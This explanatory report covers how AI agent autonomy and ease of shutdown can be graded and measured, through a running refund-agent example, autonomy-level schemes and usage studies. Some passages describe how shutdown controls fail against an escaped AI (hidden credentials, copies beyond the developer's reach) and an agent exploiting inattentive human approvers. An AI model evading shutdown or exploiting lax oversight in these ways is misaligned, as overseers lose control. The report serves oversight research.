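# Measuring how autonomous an AI system is and how quickly it can be switched off

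## What do autonomy and ease of shutdown mean for a system in use?

An AI agent is software that combines one or more AI models with tools that let it take actions such as running code, sending messages, editing records or moving money. People who depend on an agent have reason to ask how autonomous it is, meaning how far it acts without a person directing, approving or checking its actions. They also have reason to ask how easy it is to shut down, meaning how quickly people can stop it and how much of the service it supports would be lost. Neither autonomy nor ease of shutdown has an agreed unit of measurement.

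Suppose a retailer uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order and decides whether the retailer owes a refund. If it does, the agent sends an instruction to a payment processor, marks the order as refunded and emails the customer. It issues 1,200 refunds an hour, or one every three seconds. The average refund is $50, so the agent pays out $60,000 an hour, or $1,000 a minute. The retailer rents the underlying model from an AI company (the provider) and reaches it over the internet. The provider runs the model on a cloud company's machines.

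### Autonomy, capability and authority

Someone who calls the refund agent "powerful" could mean its capability, its authority or its autonomy. Capability is what the system could do if people let it. The model behind the refund agent may also be able to draft a supplier contract or write a program, but its refund work requires neither. Authority is what the retailer permits the agent to do, which is to pay refunds of up to $200, only to the card the customer used. Autonomy depends on what people do while the agent works. With the same model and permissions, autonomy is high if nobody checks a refund before the money leaves and low if a clerk approves each one.

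How autonomous an AI agent is depends partly on how many people its operator can pay to approve its actions. A clerk who spends 30 seconds on each refund can review 120 an hour, so a retailer whose agent handles 1,200 refunds an hour needs ten clerks to approve them all.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue for this separation in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They point out that developers can hold an agent's capabilities and surroundings fixed and still choose how much the user takes part. They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Having few tools reduces an agent's agency. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency but may run all day in the background with nobody watching, while an agent with many tools may stop to ask for feedback, and so have more agency and less autonomy. Authority, as used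 here, is the part of agency that a firm can write down as a list of permissions. An opinion article on AI "kill switches" in Gulf News gives a business example, noting that permission to review invoices need not include permission to release money.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's own models, treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, which the model's behaviour, the user's habits of oversight and the product's design produce together. Feng and colleagues describe what the developer intended, whereas Anthropic describes what happens in use, and the two can differ. For example, ten clerks with a new refund to review every 30 seconds may start to click "approve" without reading. The developer intended the agent to have little autonomy, but nobody is checking its work. The definition at the head of this section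 depends on what people actually do, so it would count that agent as highly autonomous.

Capability is also a poor guide to autonomy because, Anthropic infers, people give its models less latitude than the models could handle. Part of the evidence is that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work by Claude Code, its coding agent, lengthened steadily between October 2025 and January 2026. If capability alone determined their length, the company would have expected a jump with each new model. These data cover one provider's product and mostly concern programming, where people can test the output before they rely on it. Customer service tasks such as refunds could look different. When Anthropic had its model Claude score individual agent actions for autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10, the triage of customer service requests scored above 6, towards the high end of what it observed. The scores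 are more meaningful as comparisons than as absolute values.

Many systems in use are only partly autonomous. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) cites a survey published by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in November 2024. In that survey, most uses of AI at British financial firms involved some autonomous decision-making, but firms described only a small fraction as fully autonomous.

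### Five meanings of "switched off"

Suppose the refund agent starts to pay customers twice and a manager says to switch it off. That instruction has at least five readings.

| What people stop | What happens at the retailer | Who can do it | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | The agent drops a single refund | The customer or a clerk | Every other refund |
| The agent | It takes up no new refunds | The retailer | Payments already in the queue |
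| The agent's access | The payment processor rejects its instructions | The retailer or the processor | The agent's decisions and its emails |
| The model, for all users | The agent gets no more answers from the model, and neither does any other customer of the provider | The provider, or the cloud host | Copies of the model on other firms' machines |
| Effects already in motion | Staff cancel queued payments and correct records | The retailer, with the processor | Money that has already reached customers |

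The more drastic of these stops do not always include the milder ones. If the retailer cancels the agent's access to the payment system but forgets to cancel its access to email, the agent can keep telling 20 customers a minute that their money is on its way. If the provider withdraws the model, the retailer's own program keeps running, and what it does next depends on how it was written. A program that treats a missing answer as an approval will pay everybody. Treating it as a refusal instead puts the system in what engineers call a "safe state", meaning that it has halted and its halting causes no further harm.

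According to Gulf News, the British National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in guidance in August 2026 that stopping an agent's own processes may not be enough, so emergency controls may also have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models.

When an agent is shut down, the easiest thing to forget is its side effects, the changes it has already made or started outside itself, such as a payment, a message or an edited record. These continue after the agent stops. Suppose a payment processor holds each instruction for five minutes before releasing the money, and 100 payments worth $5,000 are still waiting when the agent halts. The Gulf News article concludes from a similar hypothetical case that the business would have to find out whether each payment was pending, completed or still possible to stop. Halting further edits to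 customer records does not correct the earlier ones either. The article also warns that a quiet dashboard could suggest the problem is over while connected services are still processing old instructions.

Political debate about shutdown mostly concerns switching off the whole model. In 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered a study of a "kill switch" that could disable an advanced model if serious safety problems emerged, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Such a switch would be a poor way to deal with double refunds at one shop, because it would take the model away from every other customer and leave the 100 queued payments in place.

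### Who can stop what

The user usually has the least power to stop the system. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which may be a person or another AI agent. At the retailer, the user is the customer or a chatbot that passes on the customer's complaint. Either can withdraw its own request but cannot stop the other 1,199 refunds in that hour.

The firm that deploys the agent has the most ways to stop it. It can halt one refund, halt the agent, cancel its credentials (the passwords and digital keys that let it into other systems) and try to recover the payments. Whether it acts in time depends on whether anyone has settled whose job that is. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC advised teams in May 2026 to work out before deployment who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it,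 who reviews incidents and who can stop it. These may well be different people, and the technician who knows how to disconnect the refund agent may not know how stopping refunds would affect the shop.

The provider can close the retailer's account or withdraw the model from everyone. But Anthropic reports that it cannot reliably link separate requests from a business customer into one session of agent activity, and that it sees little of the systems customers build around its models. A provider in that position could cut the retailer off, but it might not be able to distinguish the refund agent from the retailer's other uses of the same model, or know what depends on the agent. The provider can also stop only what it runs, so if the retailer had licensed a copy of the model and installed it on leased machines, the provider might have no way to switch it off.

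*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) builds a scenario around that last arrangement. A mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented data centre, and the licence gives the original developer no operational control. The paper concerns systems that have escaped their operators, a much more serious problem than a faulty refund agent, but its sequence of responses applies to ordinary deployments too. The sequence starts with monitoring by the developer or deployer, followed by revoking credentials, shutting down the model, shutting down the facility, forcing network companies to disconnect it and, finally, cutting the electricity. The paper gives a reason each response might fail. For example, revoking credentials fails if the agent holds some that no human knows about, and shutting down the model fails if copies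 are already running where the developer has no control. Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the least precise and most expensive response.

The cloud host, around the middle of that ladder, can turn off the machines, which also stops whatever else runs on them. A California state report of November 2026 would have developers prepare containment plans with their cloud providers for halting training runs, disabling agents and limiting access, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* ("California moves to take the AI off switch from the companies"). The state report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

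The state mostly acts by ordering one of the other parties to act. The California report proposes that officials be able to order an immediate halt to a model if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the state has no such power today and that the proposal is not binding until legislators approve it. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut power to data centres quickly, and that backup generation kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

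### Why autonomy and ease of shutdown are separate

A system can do more by itself without becoming harder to stop, and the refund agent can be set up to show this.

If the retailer drops all approvals, no person sees a refund before the money goes out, and the agent is as autonomous as it could be. The payment system checks a single on/off setting before it releases each payment, so a manager who changes the setting stops all payments within a second, including those in the queue. An older program that applies fixed rules then takes over the refunds, which makes the agent very easy to do without. This program is the fallback, a general term for the people, software or second model that keep a service running while the main system is off. Refunds suit this arrangement because they are repetitive. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies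 from four other countries, advises organisations to consider a full range of solutions for repetitive tasks, some of which may carry less risk than an agent.

Suppose instead that the ten clerks are back, reading every refund carefully, and that none goes out until one of them approves it. But the retailer has scrapped the old program, and a clerk needs six minutes to handle a refund from scratch, so without the agent the ten clerks can process only 100 of the 1,200 refunds due each hour. The agent is closely supervised and the clerks can halt it at any time, but the retailer cannot remove it without nearly shutting down the refund service.

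Some evidence from real use suggests that people can hand over more work to an AI system and also step in more often. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action more often than new users did, and also interrupted it more often. The company interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. It acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction.

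Autonomy and slow shutdown are separate properties, but each can make the other more harmful. Shelby observes that an autonomous component's errors spread at machine speed, before a human can intervene. If every refund is wrong and ten minutes pass before anyone stops the system, the unsupervised agent pays out $10,000 in error. Clerks who catch nine mistakes in ten would reduce that to $1,000.

Operational resilience, the practice of keeping important services running through disruption, deals with the effects of a shutdown. People who work on it assume that systems will fail and check whether the service would continue. British financial regulators, for instance, require firms to decide in advance how much disruption to each important service is tolerable. Shelby argues that rules about trustworthy AI do not settle whether a service would continue. A system can be accurate, fair and well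 documented, and the firm may still be unable to operate without it because it depends on one outside provider and nobody has rehearsed the alternative. The refund agent with ten careful clerks is in that position.

The retailer needs to know three quantities. Autonomy, at its simplest, is the share of refunds issued without a person directing, approving or checking them. Stop time runs from the start of a fault to the last effect the system causes, so it includes the time before anyone notices the fault and the time during which queued payments still go out afterwards. Service lost is the work customers were due while the agent was off, minus whatever the fallback completed. If the agent is off for two hours and the ten clerks are the only fallback, 2,200 customers are still waiting for their money at the end.

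## Can autonomy be graded from how a system is built?

A retailer can count the refunds its AI agent issues without a person checking them only once the agent is running. Designers need a grade earlier, while they are still deciding how to divide the work between people and the machine. For nearly fifty years, they have usually used a numbered scale of levels. Each level describes who is supposed to do what, but it is a weaker guide to autonomy in use because people do not always do what the designers expected.

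### Scales for submersibles and cars

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles remotely and set out a ten-step scale of the ways a person and a computer can share a decision. Later researchers adopted the scale widely. At step one the person does everything. Further up the computer offers options, then recommends one, and at step five it carries out its recommendation if the person approves. At step six it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. From step seven it acts first, and the steps differ in how much it tells the person afterwards. The refund agent with ten clerks is at step five. Without the clerks it is at step seven or above, depending on what it reports to the retailer.

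A single number for the whole job can't show that a computer does all of one part and none of another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore graded four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic. The agent with ten clerks gathers information, analyses it and sends the payment automatically, so the clerks take part only in choosing the action. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far, and they judged a design mainly by its effects on the people who work with it, including their workload and the risk that they become complacent.

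Many scales for AI agents borrow from the driving levels of the engineering society SAE International. Its standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts driving features into six levels, from 0 to 5, by which parts of the driving the system does. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 it does all the driving under defined conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. At Level 4 it does the same without needing a person ready to take over, and at Level 5 it is no longer limited to defined conditions.

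SAE International says that manufacturers assign these levels according to what they designed a feature to do, not by measurement, because no complete set of tests could verify a feature's level. A Level 4 car therefore remains Level 4 even if a test driver supervises it for the whole journey. Similarly, the person who should be ready to take over from a Level 3 car keeps that role even when asleep. SAE International's new edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions* (2026), changes the short descriptions of the levels but still defines a person's role by what the design expects, whatever the person does.

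### Five levels defined by the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al.) separates autonomy from capability and ranks agents by how much they leave to the user. The table lists its five levels and the controls each must have. The last column applies the levels to refunds as an example.

| Level | User's role | Controls the agent must have | A refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
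| 1 | Operator | The user plans the work and requests or approves each action | A clerk handles the refund and asks the agent to look up the order |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent can pass work to each other and both see its progress | The clerk and the agent divide the queue, and the clerk can take over any case |
| 3 | Consultant | The user can give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | The agent handles the refund but asks the clerk how to treat damaged goods |
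| 4 | Approver | The agent seeks approval for consequential actions, on conditions the user can set | The agent prepares the refund and the clerk approves the payment |
| 5 | Observer | An emergency off switch | The agent pays, and staff can only read its log or shut it off |

To show that a developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy, Feng and colleagues describe five versions of an imaginary agent, all with the same model, tools, computer and task. The task is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At Level 1 the user does the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises what the user finds. At Level 5 the agent delivers a finished report with its own data analysis.

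Others tie autonomy more closely to capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions and tests, reports that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). It also describes an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, on which higher autonomy becomes possible as models grow more capable. Feng and colleagues accept that capability influences autonomy but say the developer still chooses the level. They also criticise AI companies' safety policies for testing whether a system can complete a task, such as earning money, entirely by itself. An agent that fails alone but succeeds once a user clicks "approve" is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

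The argument is stronger for lowering an agent's autonomy than for raising it. A developer can always add an approval step to a capable agent. Removing the approval step from an agent that often makes mistakes will produce a Level 5 agent, but nobody should use it.

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify an agent's autonomy level. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", meaning an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The body would run private tests and issue a certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate. The certificate would hold only for a particular model, set of tools and environment. The retailer would have to renew it after giving its agent a new tool for issuing vouchers, for example.

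The proposed test is an "assisted evaluation". The tester picks a pass mark and first runs the agent on a set of tasks without any help. If the agent passes, it is Level 5. If it fails, a standby user approves or rejects its actions, as at Level 4, and then gives more help in each round until it passes. The agent's level is the one at which it passes. Reaching Level 1 takes five rounds, so the tester may instead start at a guessed level and move up or down. The paper only sketches this procedure and reports no trial of it.

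Under this procedure, an agent's level still depends partly on its capability. Suppose the refund agent decides 96% of test cases correctly by itself. It is Level 5 if the pass mark is 95% but Level 4 or below if the pass mark is 98%, even though its design is the same. The level also depends on what the tester counts as part of the agent. An agent with a built-in approval step would stall in the first round and correctly be graded Level 4. If the approval step is instead in the retailer's payment software, and the tester runs the agent without that software, the same deployment would be graded Level 5.

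### Reading the code instead

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) assess an agent by reading its orchestration code, the software around the model that passes it messages, carries out its instructions and determines what happens next. This is cheaper than running the agent and avoids the risk that it does damage during the test. They tried the method on applications built with AutoGen, a free framework for building agents.

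They score five attributes and rate each as lower, middle or higher autonomy. Two of the attributes concern the agent's possible impact:

- **Actions.** The rater looks for a setting that lets the agent run program code. If it can, the rating is higher, since code can do almost anything that software can do. A fixed set of tools gets a middle rating and conversation alone a lower one.
- **Environment.** The rater checks whether the agent's code runs inside a container, which walls it off from the rest of the machine, and whether the developer has set up a web browser for it. Running outside a container gets the higher rating.

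The other three concern oversight:

- **Orchestration.** The rater looks for a limit on how many turns the agents may take. Having no limit gets the higher rating.
- **Human in the loop.** An AutoGen setting determines whether an agent consults a person after every step, only about when to finish, or never.
- **Observability.** The rater searches for logs and for displays that would let a user follow what the agent is doing.

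Three researchers scored ten applications and then agreed on final scores. Eight of the ten let the agent run arbitrary code. Seven gave it access to both the internet and the machine it ran on, and seven never consulted a person. Three set no limit on how long the agents could continue. Every application had some kind of log or display. Cihon and colleagues found that developers mostly left AutoGen's default settings alone, so whoever sets the defaults in a popular framework may strongly influence how closely people supervise the agents built with it.

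The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.67 for orchestration and 0.65 for the human in the loop, but only 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions. Agreement on actions was low partly because developers can write their own tools or bring in other frameworks, so the AutoGen settings do not show everything an agent can do. This is a serious weakness, since a measure of impact depends on that information. The sample is also small, and the researchers chose half of the applications for their significance.

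According to Cihon and colleagues, the code does not show behaviour that emerges only in real surroundings, how an agent adjusts to its users, or its dependence on outside data and networks. Several applications, such as AutoGen Studio, are platforms on which customers build their own agents and choose how much autonomy to give them. The setting that makes an agent consult a person after every step can also mislead, because a developer can add an automatic reply that lets the agent continue after a delay if nobody answers. Feng and colleagues consider code inspection useful as a preliminary check but object that it misses the interaction between user and agent, which determines the level of autonomy under their definition. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit.

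### The refund agent under both schemes

Suppose the refund agent uses four tools in a fixed sequence to look up the order, send the payment instruction, update the record and email the customer. It runs in a container that can reach only the systems the agent needs, and it writes a log for the retailer's engineers. The ratings below extend the AutoGen scheme to this agent, which need not use AutoGen.

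| Scheme | What it grades | Nobody approves refunds | Ten clerks approve every refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | User's role | Level 5 | Level 4 |
| Cihon and colleagues | Actions | Middle | Middle |
| Cihon and colleagues | Environment | Lower | Lower |
| Cihon and colleagues | Orchestration | Lower | Lower |
| Cihon and colleagues | Human in the loop | Higher | Lower |
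| Cihon and colleagues | Observability | Middle | Middle |

The Feng levels in the table treat the clerks as the users. Under the paper's strict definition, the user is the customer, who has no say in either version. Any firm that serves the public would similarly need to treat its staff as the users.

The schemes differ in how much the clerks matter. Adding ten clerks who check every payment moves the agent down one Feng level, to Level 4, and it would be at the same level if they approved only refunds above $100. On the code scheme, the rating for the human in the loop falls from the top to the bottom, while the other four ratings stay the same. But a rater who reads only the agent's code will miss the clerks if their approval step is in the payment software.

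Neither scheme accounts for how much money an agent can pay out. If the retailer raised the agent's limit from $200 to $20,000 a refund, one mistake could cost a hundred times as much, but the agent would have the same four tools and the table would not change. A hobbyist's program that runs its own code outside a container would get a higher rating for actions than an agent that pays out $60,000 an hour.

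### Objections to levels

Autonomy levels cannot be meaningfully averaged because they are ranks, which put arrangements in order without measuring how far apart they are. Suppose half the retailer's refunds go out at Level 5, while clerks handle the other half at Level 1 with some help from the agent. The average is 3, the level at which the agent consults a clerk, but no refund is handled that way. The average also depends on how the levels are numbered. If Feng and colleagues had numbered their top level 10 instead of 5, the order would be the same, but the retailer's average would rise to 5.5. The retailer would then look more autonomous than a shop that ran everything at Level 4, whereas with the existing numbers it looks less autonomous. The same problem affects any combined score that includes a level.

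SAE International is stricter still. It treats the driving levels as names for different ways of dividing the work, denies that a higher level is better or more sophisticated, and rules out fractions such as 2.5. One car can have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 parking, so SAE applies the level to whichever feature is switched on, not to the car. The retailer can likewise report what share of refunds goes out at each level, without averaging the levels.

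Car companies have used labels that fall between the defined levels of automation. According to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*, Chinese firms advertised "L2.9 smart driving" before the government issued mandatory standards. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes a similar market for "Level 2+" systems, which can let drivers take their hands off the wheel but leave them legally responsible. From Level 3 upwards, the manufacturer is liable. Liability is only part of the reason for the retreat from Level 3, which S&P Global also blames on high costs, weak demand and slow regulation. Even so, a law that attached heavy duties to Level 5 AI agents would give developers a reason to add an "approve" button and claim Level 4.

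Scales with similar level numbers also measure different things. *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) has six levels modelled on the driving standard, while *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) has three for medical agents. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, treats the ability to decide when to hand control back to a person as a mark of higher autonomy. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) applies Mirsky's scale to agents that send email, manage files and run computer commands on their own, and places them only at Level 2 because they cannot reliably recognise when a task is beyond them. If the retailer improved its unsupervised refund agent so that it recognised doubtful cases and referred them to a clerk, the agent would rise from Level 2 to Level 3 on Mirsky's scale but drop from Level 5 to Level 4 on Feng's.

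An older dispute is about whether levels predict how people behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with Kaber that existing models may not describe what operators do in complex systems and that their predictions often fail to match real life. Other critics object that a single scale from manual to automatic implies that more automation must mean less human control. Anthropic found that experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often, which gives that objection some support.

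The best defence of levels is the more modest claim that they give engineers a common vocabulary. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) credits the standard with providing one, which grew over ten years to cover the human roles as well as the technology. SAE International likewise calls its levels a convention and denies that they indicate whether a feature is safe. On that view, a level is useful in the way a job description is. The retailer can learn from it that a Level 4 agent needs somebody to approve payments, and can check that it has hired them.

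A system's design can assign a person to supervise it, but the design does not show whether that person is actually supervising. City News Service reports that in October 2025 a Changan car in driver-assistance mode hit a stalled lorry on a Chinese expressway and killed a family of three. The system was designed for the driver to supervise throughout, but the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, and the official investigation mainly blamed distraction and over-reliance on the system.

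Feng and colleagues list meaningless approvals as an open problem at Level 4, and add that a badly behaved agent might take advantage of users who have stopped paying attention. Such approvals undermine the certificate, which is supposed to limit the agent's autonomy. If the ten clerks approve everything without reading it, the agent acts unchecked even though it is still certified at Level 4 and its code still requires a person's approval. To tell these clerks from careful ones, the retailer would have to check how often they reject refunds and how long they spend on each request.

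## Can autonomy be measured from how a system is used?

A log of a running system records how long people leave it alone and how often they step in. Engineers measured both for robots and self-driving cars before anyone measured them for AI agents. They found the results hard to interpret, because people rarely step in when a system works well or when they have stopped watching it. The same problem affects the newer figures for AI agents.

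### Robots and self-driving cars

In robotics, neglect tolerance is the length of time a robot keeps performing acceptably after its operator turns to something else. Researchers measure it by leaving the robot alone and recording how long its performance takes to fall below a level they chose beforehand. In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich, who studied how people work with robots, used it to estimate fan-out, the number of similar robots that one person can run. Their estimate also needs the interaction time, meaning how long the operator takes to get a neglected robot back up to standard:

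fan-out = (neglect tolerance + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Suppose a retailer runs a separate refund agent for each of its brands, lets the agents issue refunds without approval, and accepts an error rate of up to 2%. New products and promotions gradually make each agent's instructions outdated, so its error rate passes 2% after four hours. A supervisor needs 30 minutes to read the log and correct the instructions. Fan-out is (240 + 30) ÷ 30, so one supervisor can look after nine agents. That is an upper limit, because it assumes no two agents need attention at the same time. Cummings and colleagues later allowed for this by adding the time a robot waits for its operator. If each refund agent waits 15 minutes on average, fan-out drops to 240 ÷ (30 + 15) + 1, or about six.

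Autonomy depends on how long people actually leave a system alone, which can differ from its neglect tolerance, the length of time they could leave it alone. A supervisor at the retailer who checks each agent once a day leaves it alone for six times its neglect tolerance. The retailer would have to measure both the neglect tolerance and the actual time between checks to discover this.

The best-known count of interventions comes from tests of self-driving cars. In the mid-2010s, California's Department of Motor Vehicles began requiring companies that tested these cars on public roads to report their disengagements. A disengagement occurs when the self-driving mode switches off because the technology has failed or because safety requires the test driver to take over. Journalists ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

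The rankings were misleading, and Waymo and Cruise, two of the main companies, said so publicly in 2020. Each company judged for itself which takeovers safety had required, so one might report every time a nervous driver grabbed the wheel while another left out takeovers that a later simulation showed to be unnecessary. A mile on an empty suburban road counted the same as a mile in central San Francisco. A company could also lower its rate by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make its tests more dangerous. And driver takeovers fall to zero when the car becomes most autonomous, because it no longer has a driver.

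### Anthropic's study of its own models

Anthropic's study of February 2026 measured both time and interventions for AI agents, using data from Claude Code and from the company's public API, the connection through which other firms' software sends requests to its models. In Claude Code, the company can follow whole sessions. The API serves thousands of customers with very different uses, but there the company can examine only individual tool calls, which are single uses of a tool, such as running a command or sending an email.

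Anthropic measured how long turns last in Claude Code. A turn begins when Claude starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before falling somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that the fall may be due to an influx of new users and a return from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

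Anthropic acknowledges that turn duration is an imperfect measure of autonomy, partly because a faster model finishes the same work sooner. The company sells a fast mode that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. It would cut a 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating output to 18 minutes, even though the user would be supervising no more closely. Unlike neglect tolerance, turn duration also has no standard of acceptable performance, so a turn can count as 45 minutes long even if the work went wrong in the second minute.

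The study also put numbers on experienced users' habit of approving less and interrupting more:

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude runs with every action approved automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions of experience) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

The second row is the main evidence that experienced users still pay attention after they stop approving each action. But interruptions per turn depend on how long the turns are. If experienced users' turns last twice as long as other users' and both groups interrupt equally often per hour, experienced users will interrupt nearly twice the share of turns. Counting interruptions per hour would help show whether experienced users step in more often.

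Users may interrupt an agent even when it has made no mistake. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common cause was that users wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone. Claude also stopped by itself to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These pauses reduce autonomy without any interruption by the user. Anthropic notes that Claude may ask at the wrong moments.

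Figures from Anthropic's staff are more informative because they pair interventions with results. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. If the staff had only stopped paying attention, the success rate should not have risen. However, Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded.

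### Scoring a million actions

Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, based on the call and its context, including the developer's instructions and the earlier conversation. A risk score of 1 means a mistake would do no harm, and 10 means it could do substantial harm. Low autonomy means the agent appears to be following explicit instructions, and high autonomy means it appears to be operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy but 2.2 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk.

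Most of the overall figures are reassuring. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. Human involvement was less common for complex tasks (67% of calls) than for the simplest ones (87%). Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

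Any particular deployment can differ greatly from these averages. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. The refund agent makes four tool calls for each refund, and one of them sends such an email, so at least a quarter of its actions are irreversible by that standard. Sampling by tool call also gives long jobs more weight. A programming task with 400 file edits counts as much as 100 refunds, and software engineering made up nearly half of the sample.

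Claude can overestimate or underestimate human involvement. In manual checks, Anthropic found that Claude sometimes counted a person as involved when none was, for instance because the text included a message someone had written earlier. The company therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. But Claude, like a rater who reads only an agent's code, also misses any review that takes place elsewhere, such as in the retailer's payment software. Privacy rules prevent the company from inspecting the underlying data by hand, and it cannot always tell real actions from simulated ones. It believes that many of the riskiest groups of calls, such as those that plant hidden ways to steal passwords, are security tests.

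All of this evidence comes from one provider, Anthropic, which used its own model to classify how people use its models. Anthropic concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. That conclusion would suit any company that sells agents, but the behaviour of Anthropic's experienced users gives it some support, at least for programming.

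### Later data and other companies

A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), measured autonomy by who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, separated those about what to do from those about how to do it, and attributed each to Claude or the user. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

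In the same study, Claude took an average of around ten actions after each instruction. The average was about eight when users made most of the decisions about method, and about 16 when Claude made most of the decisions about what to do. Claude took about 12 actions per instruction for users the classifier rated as experts, compared with five for novices. People who know a subject well seem to let the agent do more on its own, which resembles the pattern in the February study.

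The retailer would learn very little from measuring actions per instruction, because its agent always takes four actions for each refund, whether or not a clerk approves the payment. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, in which software rather than a person starts the agent. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity. People are also likely to supervise it least, so figures from interactive sessions probably understate how autonomous Claude Code is overall.

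There is little evidence from other companies. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* also sorts coding agents by how long their turns last, but it sets a threshold without defining autonomy. Anthropic cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which found that agents in real use tend to be simple and supervised by people. None of this gives an industry-wide figure, and two companies that count turns differently could report different numbers for identical use.

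### Why METR's time horizon measures something else

The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. People easily mistake this figure for a measure of autonomy. Anthropic contrasts METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with turns in Claude Code, of which only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. METR has since estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which is about the limit of what METR can reliably measure with its current tasks.

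The five hours is how long a person would need, while the 42 minutes is how long the model actually ran. A refund that takes a clerk six minutes to handle from scratch may take an agent seconds. METR also tests models with no one to consult and no real consequences, so it measures capability. A model with a 16-hour horizon has very little autonomy if a person approves each of its actions. The retailer's old rule-based refund program could run unattended for months, yet it would fail nearly all of METR's tasks.

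Anthropic accepts that the two figures are not directly comparable but still uses them to support its inference that models could handle more latitude. The support is weak because a time horizon of five hours means that the model fails half of the five-hour tasks, and few people would leave an agent alone with work that it gets wrong half the time.

### What financial firms report

Outside programming, most of the available figures come from asking firms what they do. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey on the subject by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). It received 196 responses, and 105 firms completed the full version, which included questions about agents. Firms could report more than one kind of agent. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms used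 agents to support decisions and 46% had agents that act within predefined rules. Agents with "conditional autonomy", which need people to approve certain actions, were reported by 22%. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which can start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time.

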